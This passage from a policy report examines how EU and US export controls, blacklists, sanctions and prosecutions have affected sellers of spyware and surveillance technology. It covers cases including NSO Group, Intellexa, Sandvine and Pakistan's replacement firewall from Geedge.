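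A change in the mix of products explains only part of the fall in the refusal rate. In 2017, the only year for which refusals are broken down by category, authorities turned down 13 of 29 proposed exports of intrusion software (45 per cent) and 20 of 188 proposed exports of mobile interception equipment (11 per cent). Intrusion software made up a smaller share of applications in 2024, which by itself would lower the overall rate. But at the 2017 refusal rates, the 18 applications for intrusion software and 233 for interception systems in 2024 would have produced about 33 refusals, compared with the actual total of 13 across all categories.

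So either the licensing offices had become more lenient or the applications had become less objectionable. The second is quite possible, since companies that were refused licences in 2019 had good reason not to apply for the same destinations again. Determining which happened would require knowing which countries the approved exports were for.

Between 2022 and 2024, refusal rates fell for both surveillance items and other dual-use goods, but more steeply for surveillance items. Measured against individual licences, which cover one exporter and one customer, refusals fell from 14 per cent to about 4 per cent for surveillance items, and from about 4.5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent for other dual-use goods. Authorities were still more likely to refuse surveillance exports in 2024, but by a much smaller margin.

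Licence counts also obscure differences in scale, since one licence may cover a single IMSI catcher and another a national monitoring centre. On its reporting forms, the Commission asks for the value in euros of refused surveillance exports but not of approved ones, so the public can learn how much business the controls cost European companies but not how much they allowed.

### What Human Rights Watch found when it asked

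Outsiders can't tell which tools exporters applied to sell to which countries, because the Commission collects figures on technology and destination separately. The 2021 regulation requires an annual report with the number of applications by item, the member state, the destinations and the decisions. But under guidelines the Commission issued in January 2024, each state fills in four separate forms: applications by type of technology, applications by destination, total licences, and total refusals with their value.

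When a state lists the products and destinations in export applications separately, readers can't match them. Suppose a state reports two applications for spyware and two for interception systems, and lists two for Switzerland and two for Azerbaijan. The spyware could have been for either country. If the state also reports two refusals, readers can't tell whether it stopped the sales to Azerbaijan or the sales to Switzerland.

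Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the licensing authorities of all 27 EU member states for the forms they had sent to Brussels. When an authority refused, the researchers usually exhausted the national appeals, and in six countries they took the case to an outside oversight body. Seven states handed over the documents. Eight authorities, two of them regional offices in the same country, replied that they had reported no surveillance exports in the previous five years. The rest, including France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are some of the largest exporters, refused or did not answer. One government refused to release data that a ministry had already published on its website in another form.

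Two of the states that refused had first asked the Commission what to say. Emails that Human Rights Watch later obtained show that both states copied the Commission's wording almost word for word. The Commission also refused a request for its own copies, arguing that the data were confidential, that they concerned decisions still in progress, and that states had sent them over an encrypted system.

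The seven sets of documents covered licences or applications for exports to more than two dozen countries with well-documented records of abusive surveillance. In many cases, they showed where a member state's licensed exports were meant to go. Human Rights Watch used two of these cases as examples.

Bulgaria listed its licences by destination, which the forms don't require. Its list shows that in 2022 it approved exports of intrusion software, telephone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan, whose authorities regularly arrest journalists and activists. Between 2020 and 2023, it also approved surveillance exports to 20 other countries, including Morocco, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

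Poland's forms for 2023 contained applications for only one kind of technology, interception systems, and no refusals, so every country on its list must have got a licence for them. The list included Rwanda, whose government had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had examined whether the goods might be used to violate human rights, and that "no such risk was identified". Finding no risk at all in Rwanda is hard to defend, although an official could reasonably argue that the risk was acceptable for a particular customer, perhaps a telephone company legally required to assist the police. The ministry's answer suggests that an agency can carry out a human rights review without learning much from it.

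More detail on Bulgaria followed in June, when Human Rights Watch (2026) described leaked-looking but apparently genuine export records for one company, Circles.

The researchers checked the files' metadata and matched their export codes against those in the Bulgarian ministry's earlier reply. Circles belongs to the same group as NSO Group. Its records run from 2018 to 2023 and contain one-year licences for 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The customers were intelligence services, armed forces, police, regional governments and private companies.

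The licences cover four products. One locates a phone using information from the mobile network. Another remotely intercepts a target's calls, most likely through weaknesses in SS7, the system that routes calls between telephone networks. A third sends a command to a mobile operator to give a chosen device a new internet address, probably so that the product's user can intercept the device's traffic. The last is a line of IMSI catchers. Bulgarian officials knew what the products were when they approved the applications, so the problem was not a gap in the control list.

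A licence doesn't show that Circles shipped anything, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, and the company did not answer its questions. Some of the licences date from before the new regulation took effect in September 2021, so they aren't evidence that it failed. Human Rights Watch also picked Azerbaijan and Rwanda because there was already so much evidence of abuse there. The two cases prove that the EU system allows such licences, but with the largest exporters silent, nobody outside government can say how common they are.

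The Bulgarian minister replied that the country does not allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments, and declined to discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. In 2019, Bulgaria and Cyprus had already denied a claim by the investment firm Novalpina Capital that they had granted NSO Group export licences. Bulgaria's denial may have been literally true, since the licences in these records went to NSO's sister company, Circles.

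### Is the secrecy justified?

The Commission says it does not publish more detailed figures because there are few exporters and the figures might identify them. It adds in its guidelines that a table of licences by both item and destination could undercut restrictive decisions, presumably because a company could see which sales one member state had refused and offer to make them from another.

Human Rights Watch answers that EU law on confidential statistics does not apply because the forms contain only totals and country codes, with no company names.

 

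This reply is weaker than it looks, because the same law also protects data that identify a company indirectly. Bromley and Maletta found only one manufacturer in each of Austria, Croatia, Luxembourg and Slovenia, so a table row listing the country, product and destination would identify the firm.

But the EU regulation calls for figures by item, member state and destination, and the legislators who wrote it knew how small the industry was. The United Kingdom and Switzerland publish dual-use data detailed enough to identify licences for surveillance tools, and Switzerland does the same for refusals, yet both countries still have surveillance industries. Public disclosure in the United States is closer to the EU's. A law of August 2025 requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to report to Congress every year on licence applications, but the public will see only aggregate statistics.

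### Israel's shorter list of destinations

Israel instead limited where companies could sell. In November 2021, about three weeks after the United States put NSO Group on the Entity List, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries open to exporters of cyber tools from 102 to 37. Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those removed. Most of those that remained were democracies.

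On paper, this was a bigger restriction than anything the EU has done. A list of permitted destinations spares officials from judging each customer, and this one applied to Israel, which had 11 of the 43 spyware manufacturers that Bromley and Maletta counted, more than any other country. Its effect is very hard to measure because Israel keeps its licensing decisions secret, so outsiders can't compare sales before and after. The 11 manufacturers were active in August 2025, so the shorter list evidently did not end the industry, but their survival doesn't show who was still buying.

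The Circles records suggest that a corporate group could get around such a list by applying for licences in another country. Bulgaria approved exports to Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates by a company in NSO's group. Human Rights Watch does not date each licence, so some or all of them may predate the Israeli decision. Even so, a group with offices in two countries can apply in both, and a refusal in one does not prevent approval in the other.

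### Three gaps in the law

Each EU member state decides on its own export licences. Governments share information about refusals and meet in Brussels to discuss them, but the Commission can't overrule an approval. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar. Swiss law leaves officials less discretion. Since 2015, they have had to refuse a permit for internet or mobile surveillance goods if there is reason to believe the final recipient will use them for repression.

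National discretion also leaves expertise uneven across the EU. According to the European Commission, the whole EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff in 2024 to administer controls on more than 1,800 kinds of dual-use items. Controls on software require specialists who can trace electronic transfers, and Bromley and Maletta doubt that smaller states have them. SIPRI found no surveillance manufacturer with its main production site in Bulgaria or Poland, yet both countries' licensing offices were deciding on sales to repressive governments.

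Remote services pose a different problem for export law, which developed around physical goods and, later, files, both of which cross a border at a particular moment. A spyware company can instead keep the software on its own servers and let a foreign police force log in, so the customer uses the tool without receiving a copy. Some spyware vendors already appear to work this way. Whether such access counts as an export depends on how each government interprets its rules. The preamble to the EU regulation encourages member states to agree on an approach to cloud computing, and they are preparing common guidelines.

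Export licensing is harder still to apply when the company does the hacking itself and sends the client only the stolen emails. If no controlled item crosses a border, the company may not need an export licence. Since 2015, Germany has required licences for technical support to surveillance systems that a company has already exported. This rule could cover some of these services, but the EU did not copy it. Switzerland's law on private security companies might cover hacking for a foreign state, because it requires these companies to notify the government of their work abroad and bans services that would undermine Swiss obligations under human rights law.

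Most transfers between EU member states need no licence. The EU requires one only for especially sensitive items, which it lists in a separate annex. The annex includes some powerful decryption tools but none of the five Wassenaar surveillance categories. A company in one member state can therefore supply spyware to the government of another without the checks that would apply to a sale outside the EU. Sales within the EU also carry a risk of abuse. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 that some EU governments had used spyware on critics and opponents for purely political purposes. Bromley and Maletta recommend moving more surveillance tools into the annex.

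### Voluntary codes and the 2026 evaluation

Two international initiatives aim to fill some of these gaps without new law. At a summit in March 2023, 25 states endorsed the American-led code of conduct on export controls and human rights. They promised to develop common guidelines for assessing exports and to share information about transfers and refusals. The code may be most useful for its scope, since it refers to "surveillance tools and other technologies", which is broad enough to include facial recognition. Its signatories have thus accepted in principle that they should use export controls against the misuse of overt tools, though few have put such tools on their control lists.

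The Pall Mall Process, which began in 2024, covers only commercial hacking tools, but it addresses their development, purchase and use as well as their export. Including purchase and use matters for European governments that buy spyware, because export licences do not restrain domestic customers. Companies, academics and campaign groups take part alongside governments. The participants produced a code of practice for states in April 2025 and planned another for industry. Neither code can stop a sale. A government that breaks its promise faces embarrassment at most, and only if someone finds out about the licence.

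Binding changes in Europe would have to come through the regulation, which the Commission has begun to review. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced an overall evaluation, required by the regulation, to identify shortcomings and lessons. Specialists had until 11 September to respond to a consultation, and a separate one for the general public closed on 15 October.

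Human Rights Watch wants the EU to use the evaluation to make licensing data more open and to require exporters to publish their human rights checks. The Commission also wants less burden on legitimate trade, fair conditions for exporters and a competitive European industry, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission said changes may be needed to address new security threats while reducing paperwork for companies. These aims need not conflict with better reporting, but companies that want fewer forms will probably oppose it. Even if the Commission proposes stronger rules, they may take years to adopt. The last revision took nearly five years from proposal to adoption, and its biometric controls were dropped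 before the formal proposal was published.

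## How suppliers responded to controls, blacklists and sanctions

Licensing offices rule on one sale at a time, while blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions put pressure on the whole company and so show more clearly whether suppliers change. The best-known companies have responded very differently. One left dozens of countries, while others changed their names and owners but little else.

### Sandvine gave up dozens of countries

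The Canadian company Sandvine makes deep packet inspection equipment, mostly for ordinary traffic management. Such equipment can also redirect a phone to a page that infects it with spyware. In February 2024, the US government put Sandvine on the Entity List. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) names Egypt, Belarus and Russia among the governments Sandvine had supplied.

Sandvine announced a new business model that September, and on 21 October the US government took it off the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List* (2024), the company had by then left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. It gave itself until the end of 2025 to leave those, and until 31 March 2025 to stop serving its Egyptian customers. It also changed its leadership, set up an ethics committee to review sales, and promised one per cent of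 its profits to digital rights groups.

The listing put pressure on Sandvine by restricting what it could buy. Its inspection software runs on servers, and American companies supply many of the processors and network components inside them. Sandvine's customers in democracies are large network operators that can't risk depending on a vendor that may be unable to deliver spare parts. Lenders and investors can also see the risk of losing those customers. Francisco Partners, a Californian private equity firm, had bought Sandvine in 2017, and Access Now credits investors with leading the change of ownership and board after the listing. Those investors presumably had more to lose in North America and Europe than in Egypt.

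The American officials who handled Sandvine's case present it as proof that the list can reform companies. They are probably right about Sandvine, since the exits came within months of the listing, after the company had ignored years of criticism. But the officials were judging their own policy, and they did so early. Access Now, which had campaigned for the listing, welcomed the reforms but pointed out that the US government removed Sandvine only about a month after the company announced them in a press release. It asked the government to publish its criteria for removal and to put companies on probation, with public reports and possible relisting if they did not carry out their reforms.

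There is a good case for a probation period, which would have rewarded Sandvine while keeping some pressure on it. Once Sandvine was off the list, it could buy American goods again, even though it had not finished 24 of the exits it had promised. But if it had stayed on the list until every exit was complete, other listed companies might have concluded that reform brings no benefit.

Access Now asked Sandvine to name the governments it had dropped as customers and to disable the monitoring and blocking functions of equipment it left behind. Ending a contract stops updates and technical support, but the equipment stays in the network. Sandvine renamed itself AppLogic Networks in January 2025, which makes its promises a little harder to track. At least one former customer, Pakistan, found another supplier.

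### NSO Group got poorer and kept going

The US government blacklisted NSO Group in November 2021, together with Candiru, a smaller Israeli spyware maker. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel lobbies hard to get controversial spy firm off US blacklist* (2021), Israel's defence ministry said it would press Washington to reverse the decision. The US government did not reverse it.

NSO then ran into severe financial trouble. The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case* reports that it laid off about 100 employees in 2022 and defaulted on $500 million of debt, and that creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023. Gizmodo reports that the listing and the resulting stigma also derailed a sale to American buyers.

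It is hard to say how much of this the listing caused. In July 2021, four months before the listing, an international group of journalists had published an investigation of Pegasus targets. Three weeks after the listing, news came that Israel had cut its list of permitted export destinations. WhatsApp was already suing NSO, and Apple sued in the same month as the listing. NSO had also long been in financial trouble. The listing very likely made refinancing harder, since few lenders want a borrower on an American blacklist, but a company with that much debt and that many opponents might have defaulted anyway.

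NSO is a private company, so there is no public series of its revenue, but testimony in the WhatsApp case provides a few figures. The Record reports that NSO received at least $31 million in 2019 for the tools that broke into phones through WhatsApp, and charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence. *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (2025) reports the chief executive's testimony that Pegasus customers were paying between $3 million and $30 million after the listing. He also told the court that the company was struggling to stay in business.

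He was arguing against a large damages award, so he had good reason to make the company sound poor. Its research budget may be a better guide to its condition. NSO's research unit, which finds flaws in phone software and works out how to exploit them, spent about 52 million dollars in 2023 and 59 million in 2024. Some of that increase may only reflect that phones have become harder to break into. Still, NSO was able to raise its research spending by 13 per cent three years after it was blacklisted, so it had not lost its ability to make its product.

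WhatsApp's lawsuit may have threatened NSO more than the listing did. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge found the award excessive and cut it to $4 million, but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO asked the court to suspend the order, calling the threat "irreparable, potentially existential". The order forbids one of the things NSO's customers pay for, whereas a trade blacklist makes it harder for a spyware company to get supplies and money.

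NSO responded to the listing mainly by lobbying against it. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, counts at least 7.6 million dollars in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, less than NSO would earn from three of its lowest-paying Pegasus customers. The company tried to get the listing onto the agenda for President Biden's July 2022 meeting with the Israeli prime minister. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, its lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state. In May 2025, its lobbyists sought a meeting with National Security Council staff, who refused. Bromley and Maletta note reports from the same month that the Trump administration had decided to keep the listing.

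The company then tried changing its owners. A group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought it in 2025. That November, David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and former bankruptcy lawyer to Donald Trump, became chairman. Friedman said he would use his ties to the administration to rebuild the business and win American police forces as customers. The chief executive and a former majority owner left early in 2026. Israel's defence ministry still supervises the company, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

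In March 2026, NSO was still trying to get off the list. It had published a transparency report that made many promises about human rights, but *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* found no concrete evidence in the report to support them. Sandvine's commitments had been more specific, giving a number of countries and a deadline.

In *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) suggests that American ownership could make a company's place on the US blacklist redundant, because the list covers only foreign companies. Candiru's experience gives reason to doubt that a change of ownership is enough by itself. The company renamed itself Saito Tech and retained a Washington law firm from 2021 to 2024 to get itself removed from the list. In April 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners bought it for 30 million dollars, which the Israeli press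 described as a way round the US restrictions. Panagiotopoulos reports that it was still on the list a year later.

### Pegasus after the listing

None of this stopped governments from using Pegasus. In September 2023, researchers reported finding it on the phones of an exiled Russian editor and an employee of a Washington-based civil society group. The Knight First Amendment Institute cited both cases when it urged the Biden administration not to relent. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes the hacking of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, while he sat on the committee investigating Pegasus. The Parliament set up that committee in 2022, after the listing.

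The most recent cases come from Serbia. In September 2026, Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines the phones of suspected victims, confirmed a Pegasus infection there, the first it had established forensically that year. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) quotes a Serbian digital rights foundation that called this the country's biggest wave of spyware surveillance so far. By October, a few weeks before parliamentary elections, the confirmed and suspected targets included a prosecutor and a university rector who supported anti-government protests, according to *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026).

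Citizen Lab can only count infections on phones it examines, so one confirmed infection by September does not necessarily mean a decline from earlier years. The Serbian cases show that somebody could still use Pegasus against critics of a government in Europe nearly five years after the listing.

That persistence is a little surprising, because Pegasus, unlike a camera, depends on continuing service from its supplier. Each time Apple or Google repairs a flaw, the spyware needs a new way in. Amnesty International analysed NSO's internal documents and concluded that the company runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay the data, and that it monitors its customers' systems (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). For years the company has said that it has no access to what its customers collect. It did not respond when the Polish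 prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged in December 2026 that it had full access to material gathered by the previous government. If Amnesty is right, a blacklist severe enough to close NSO would soon weaken every copy of Pegasus in use, but the actual blacklist left the company with enough money to keep the service running.

### Intellexa was many companies in many countries

Predator, the main rival to Pegasus, comes from the Intellexa Consortium, which the Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) calls "a complex web of holding companies and vendors". When the US government put Intellexa on the Entity List in July 2023, it had to name four companies in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary. This structure makes Intellexa difficult to blacklist, since a customer can sign with whichever company is not yet on the list. Intellexa is not the only such group. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical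 Beasts and where to find them* (2024) maps links between 435 entities in 42 countries across the spyware market.

The Treasury's sanctions of March and September 2024 went further by naming people as well as companies. An executive can quickly register a new company to get around sanctions on an old one, but personal sanctions are harder to evade. Banks outside the United States often refuse sanctioned customers to protect their own access to dollars.

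Exposure and sanctions seem to have only interrupted the use of Intellexa's Predator spyware. Spyware needs servers to deliver it and collect stolen data, and researchers can find these by scanning the internet for computers with the same distinctive settings. The security firm Recorded Future saw much of Predator's server network become inactive in spring 2024, after the firm's researchers exposed it and the Treasury imposed its first sanctions. By September the network was active again, with probable customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2025, the firm reported a previously unknown customer in Mozambique. Researchers can infer from servers that a customer is probably active, but they learn little about whom it is watching. However, a new customer more than a year after the sanctions suggests that Intellexa could still sell Predator, perhaps through intermediaries.

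In December 2025, Amnesty International published evidence that Intellexa had kept remote access to its customers' Predator systems. That same month, the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to the company. Officials said the three had distanced themselves from Intellexa, but Senate Democrats objected strongly. Sandvine had to give the US government a public list of reforms before it could get off the Entity List. The public has much less information about whether these three people took comparable steps.

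### FinFisher, Amesys and the criminal courts

After Wassenaar members agreed to control spyware, FinFisher, the German maker of the FinSpy spyware, reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in states outside the group. Bromley and Maletta trace the report partly to a Swiss newspaper, which wrote in August 2015 that the federal government had scared a spyware maker out of Switzerland. The Swiss had just tightened their own rules. The move was a limited success for Switzerland, which was no longer responsible for that company's exports, but it may have made no difference to FinFisher's customers.

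FinFisher stayed in Munich, where prosecutors could reach it. In 2019, German campaign groups filed a complaint that its FinSpy spyware had turned up on a website aimed at the Turkish opposition, although the German government had not licensed its export. Police searched the company's offices in 2020, and it filed for insolvency in early 2022 after prosecutors seized its accounts. In May 2023, prosecutors charged four former managers with selling the spyware to Turkey's secret service without a licence. The company had allegedly disguised the deal, worth about 5 million euros, by using a firm in Bulgaria.

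So a company that had escaped one set of controls closed because of another. The central question in the case against it was whether a licence existed. Prosecutors therefore did not need to prove what Turkish agents had done with the product or to whom.

The French case over Amesys's monitoring system for Libya is much more ambitious and far slower. In 2012 Amesys sold the product line to a group around one of its managers, who continued the business through Nexa Technologies in France and a sister company in Dubai. The successor business renamed the system and sold a version of it to Egypt. French judges are investigating both sales. To convict the indicted executives of complicity in torture, a court would have to link the equipment to particular acts of torture and establish what the sellers knew at the time.

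Nexa later joined the alliance of companies that sold Predator. A 2023 investigation by journalists and civil society groups found that Nexa had sold the spyware to Egypt, Vietnam and Madagascar. Nexa has since become RB 42, which told Panagiotopoulos that it never designed or sold spyware and had no ownership ties to Intellexa. It also said that another French company had bought its activities and that it "is terminated". Related surveillance businesses have traded under at least three names over some fifteen years, and the criminal case about the first business is not finished.

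Greek prosecutors used ordinary hacking law. On 26 February 2026, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder Tal Dilian, of illegally accessing computer systems, breaching personal data and violating the secrecy of telecommunications. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of Predator's targets, waited almost five years for the verdict. The executives face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences pending appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance.

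This route has the advantage of requiring neither an export nor torture, but it does need victims in a country whose prosecutors are willing to act. That rules out most of the countries whose governments worry campaigners, and the route is rare even in Europe. Rijtano found that authorities in Spain and Hungary had cited national security to deny victims basic information about the surveillance. In December 2026, after a change of government, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus, but the case concerned those who used the spyware rather than the company that made it.

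Prosecution could be the strongest deterrent, because a manager who risks prison can't escape by changing the company's name. But delay weakens it, because a manager considering a doubtful sale today might not face trial until the 2030s.

### Chinese camera makers kept growing abroad

In October 2019, the US government put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Most were police bodies, but eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

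Hikvision's foreign sales rose from roughly 14 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing, to about 26 billion in 2024, an average of around 11 per cent a year. Foreign customers accounted for a little over a quarter of its revenue in both years. Those sales might have grown faster without the listing, and they include shop and office cameras as well as police systems. But nothing in the figures resembles what happened to NSO or Sandvine.

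Like Sandvine's, Hikvision's listing restricted what the company could buy, but Hikvision could replace much of what it lost because ordinary cameras do not need the most advanced chips and China has a large electronics industry. Restrictions on buying its products threatened its foreign sales more directly. In November 2022, the US communications regulator stopped authorising new Hikvision and Dahua video equipment for sale in the United States, which closed part of a rich market. Such rules protect the country that adopts them but not people under surveillance elsewhere.

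SenseTime had a harder time, though the blacklist may not have been the cause. In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, found Chinese investors, many of them backed by the state, and raised about 740 million dollars before the end of the month. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, apparently mainly because Chinese cities were spending less on surveillance systems, and SenseTime moved much of its business to generative AI. I would not count the decline as a success for the Entity List, although restrictions on advanced chips probably hurt the company.

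China's size also affects whether Washington uses the list. By June 2026, a panel of US departments had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration delayed adding them to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Why Sandvine changed and the others mostly did not

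Sandvine needed American hardware, and most of its product had legitimate uses. It could drop 56 countries and still have a business selling traffic management to network operators in democracies. NSO has no similar second business. It mainly needs skilled people and undiscovered flaws in phones, and it can find both outside the United States. If it gave up every government likely to misuse Pegasus, it would lose a good part of its market.

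A supplier's owners matter because they decide which market to keep. Paragon Solutions, an Israeli spyware maker that the US government never blacklisted, hired Washington advisers in 2019 to help write its ethical commitments, and later paid lobbyists at least $380,000 over three years. It won a $2 million contract with the US immigration enforcement agency in 2024, and an American private equity firm bought it late that year. When researchers found its spyware on the phones of Italian activists and journalists in early 2025, Paragon cut ties with its Italian customers. An Italian parliamentary committee later found the surveillance of the activists lawful, which the activists dispute. Paragon's caution did not prevent the scandal, but the company had American customers to lose and acted within weeks, whereas NSO had spent years denying and lobbying.

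Some investors have also come to see spyware as a risk. In May 2024 the American firm Paladin Capital, which had once backed a maker of hacking tools, organised a voluntary pledge not to invest in spyware, but only eight other funds signed. NSO's new owners evidently still saw an opportunity in the business.

Relocating is easiest for companies with only a few dozen engineers and some servers. Intellexa and FinFisher could move work to wherever the rules were looser, while Sandvine had large customers and supply contracts that relocating would not have saved. Hikvision did not need to move because its own government was both a customer and a protector. Israel similarly advocated for NSO in Washington, but Sandvine had no comparable sponsor.

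These four explanations all fit Sandvine, so its case cannot show which mattered most. The company depended on American goods, had investors with better options, could not easily move and had no government fighting for it. With one clear success and a handful of famous failures, nobody can separate the effects of the four. NSO may soon provide a better test, since it now has American owners who want American customers but still has a protective government and a product with few innocent uses. If the US government were to make removal from the blacklist depend on NSO leaving named countries by fixed dates, NSO's response would show how much the owners' ambitions matter. If the government removes NSO without such terms, other spyware makers will learn that they can get off the blacklist by appointing a well-connected chairman instead of giving up customers.

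## Whether buyers found other suppliers

Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge Networks took over the work. The change is unusually well documented because more than 100,000 of Geedge's internal files later leaked. Journalists and human rights groups studied the files for almost a year and published their findings in September 2025. The case gives sceptics of export controls a strong example of a buyer finding another supplier, though Sandvine's departure was slightly different from an export ban.

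### Pakistan's national firewall

A national firewall inspects traffic at a country's main network connections and blocks whatever the government forbids. Pakistan calls its firewall the Web Monitoring System, and the telecom regulator issued the first tender for it in 2018. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) describes a plan for software to crawl the web and block pages containing "immoral" keywords. The technology wasn't good enough for that, but the system did block websites, using deep packet inspection equipment from Sandvine. Amnesty International dates the installation to 2018, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn to 2019.

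The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) reports that Sandvine quit Pakistan "amid growing scrutiny" of its work there. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes the exit to US sanctions, but the US government did not blacklist Sandvine until February 2024. Sandvine may have left because it expected sanctions. It is unclear whether Canadian export licensing played any part. Amnesty International wrote to Canada's Trade Controls Bureau, which acknowledged the letter but didn't answer Amnesty's questions.

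Pakistan turned to Geedge after Sandvine withdrew under public pressure. A formal ban might have had somewhat different effects. It could have covered spare parts from other Western companies, and a sudden cut-off would have left the government less time to find a replacement. But neither Canada nor the United States decides what a Chinese software company may sell, so a ban on Sandvine probably would not have kept Geedge out.

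Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. An internal status document dated 8 December 2023 lists the company's equipment at four points in Pakistan's network: an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges, and an undersea cable landing station. The system's block list already had 650,000 entries. Any gap between Sandvine and Geedge therefore lasted less than a year. It may have been much shorter, or there may have been none, because Sandvine's equipment could have kept working after the company left.

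Geedge apparently built the early version of its system partly on that equipment. It also reused devices made by the American company Niagara Networks that copy traffic from fibre-optic cables so that another machine can inspect it. A Hamson, a Pakistani contractor that had received Sandvine shipments, helped to install and maintain the replacement. The government therefore kept its access to the cables, some of its hardware and at least one experienced contractor, and mainly needed software from a new supplier.

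Sandvine told The Globe and Mail that it was unaware of Geedge, and that any hardware Geedge had reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no special Sandvine capability. The defence is reasonable, but it also suggests that disabling the equipment, as Access Now had asked, would have achieved little, because Pakistan would still have had ordinary servers on which Geedge could install its own software.

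### Was the new system better, worse or dearer?

According to Amnesty International, the new system was considerably more capable. It can block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship by sending their traffic through an encrypted connection to another country. It can link a website visit to a particular phone and SIM card, with the help of Pakistan's national identity database. It can also read unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* (2025) adds that it can block two million active sessions at a time.

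An operator could do these things, but the list doesn't show how often Pakistani officials do them. Some of these capabilities may not have been new, because Sandvine's equipment could also redirect phones to spyware. Blocking VPNs is probably the most important improvement, since a firewall is of limited use to a censor if people can evade it with a free app.

Pakistan had replaced a Canadian traffic management product with Geedge's, which is much closer to what China uses on its own population. In a 2026 analysis of the leaked source code, Ablove, Walker and colleagues built and ran a copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They used small peculiarities of the code, such as the way it generates random numbers, to identify similar installations inside China's own firewall. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*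 describes the product as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems.

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) measured some of the blocking from inside Pakistan. They extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the leak, tried to open an encrypted connection to each one 25 times, and found 113,796 of them blocked in Pakistan. They ran the same test on a standard list of the million most popular websites and found 19,406 blocked in Pakistan, compared with 1,713 in Myanmar and 86 in Algeria.

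No equivalent test was done before 2023, so nobody can tell from these figures how much blocking Geedge added. The method also has some error, because a connection can fail for reasons other than censorship. Myanmar's government uses Geedge's product too, yet by this measure it blocks less than a tenth as many popular sites. The equipment limits what a government can block, but how much it blocks within that limit is a political decision.

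The replacement may be worse for Pakistan in one respect, because it leaves the country dependent on Beijing. Geedge's staff manage the system remotely from China, and Global Voices reports that the company has shared data about its clients' internet users with students at a Chinese state research laboratory. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains that local officials can choose which VPNs to block, but Geedge controls the underlying inspection software and its updates. The company also combines the VPN server addresses from all its deployments into one database, so a server discovered in Ethiopia can go on a block list in Pakistan almost immediately. Pakistani officials might value the better block list even if they dislike this dependence.

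The price is harder to assess. Amnesty International cites media reports that in November 2023 the government redirected five billion rupees, about $18 million, from a technology research fund to the wider programme that includes the firewall. In February 2024, according to Dawn, a cabinet committee approved ten billion rupees for the same programme. There was no public tender for the new firewall. Dawn gives no price for Sandvine's system, and the programme covered more than the firewall, so these sums don't show whether Geedge's system cost more, but if it did, the government still bought it.

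On the four outcomes, Pakistan changed its supplier and gained capability. Sandvine's withdrawal may not have caused all of that gain, because if Sandvine had stayed, it would presumably have improved its product, and Pakistan might have bought the upgrade. The proper comparison is between Geedge's system and what Sandvine would have been selling by the end of 2023. No one can know what that product would have been, but it would probably have been better than the 2018 system.

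### American and French parts in a Chinese firewall

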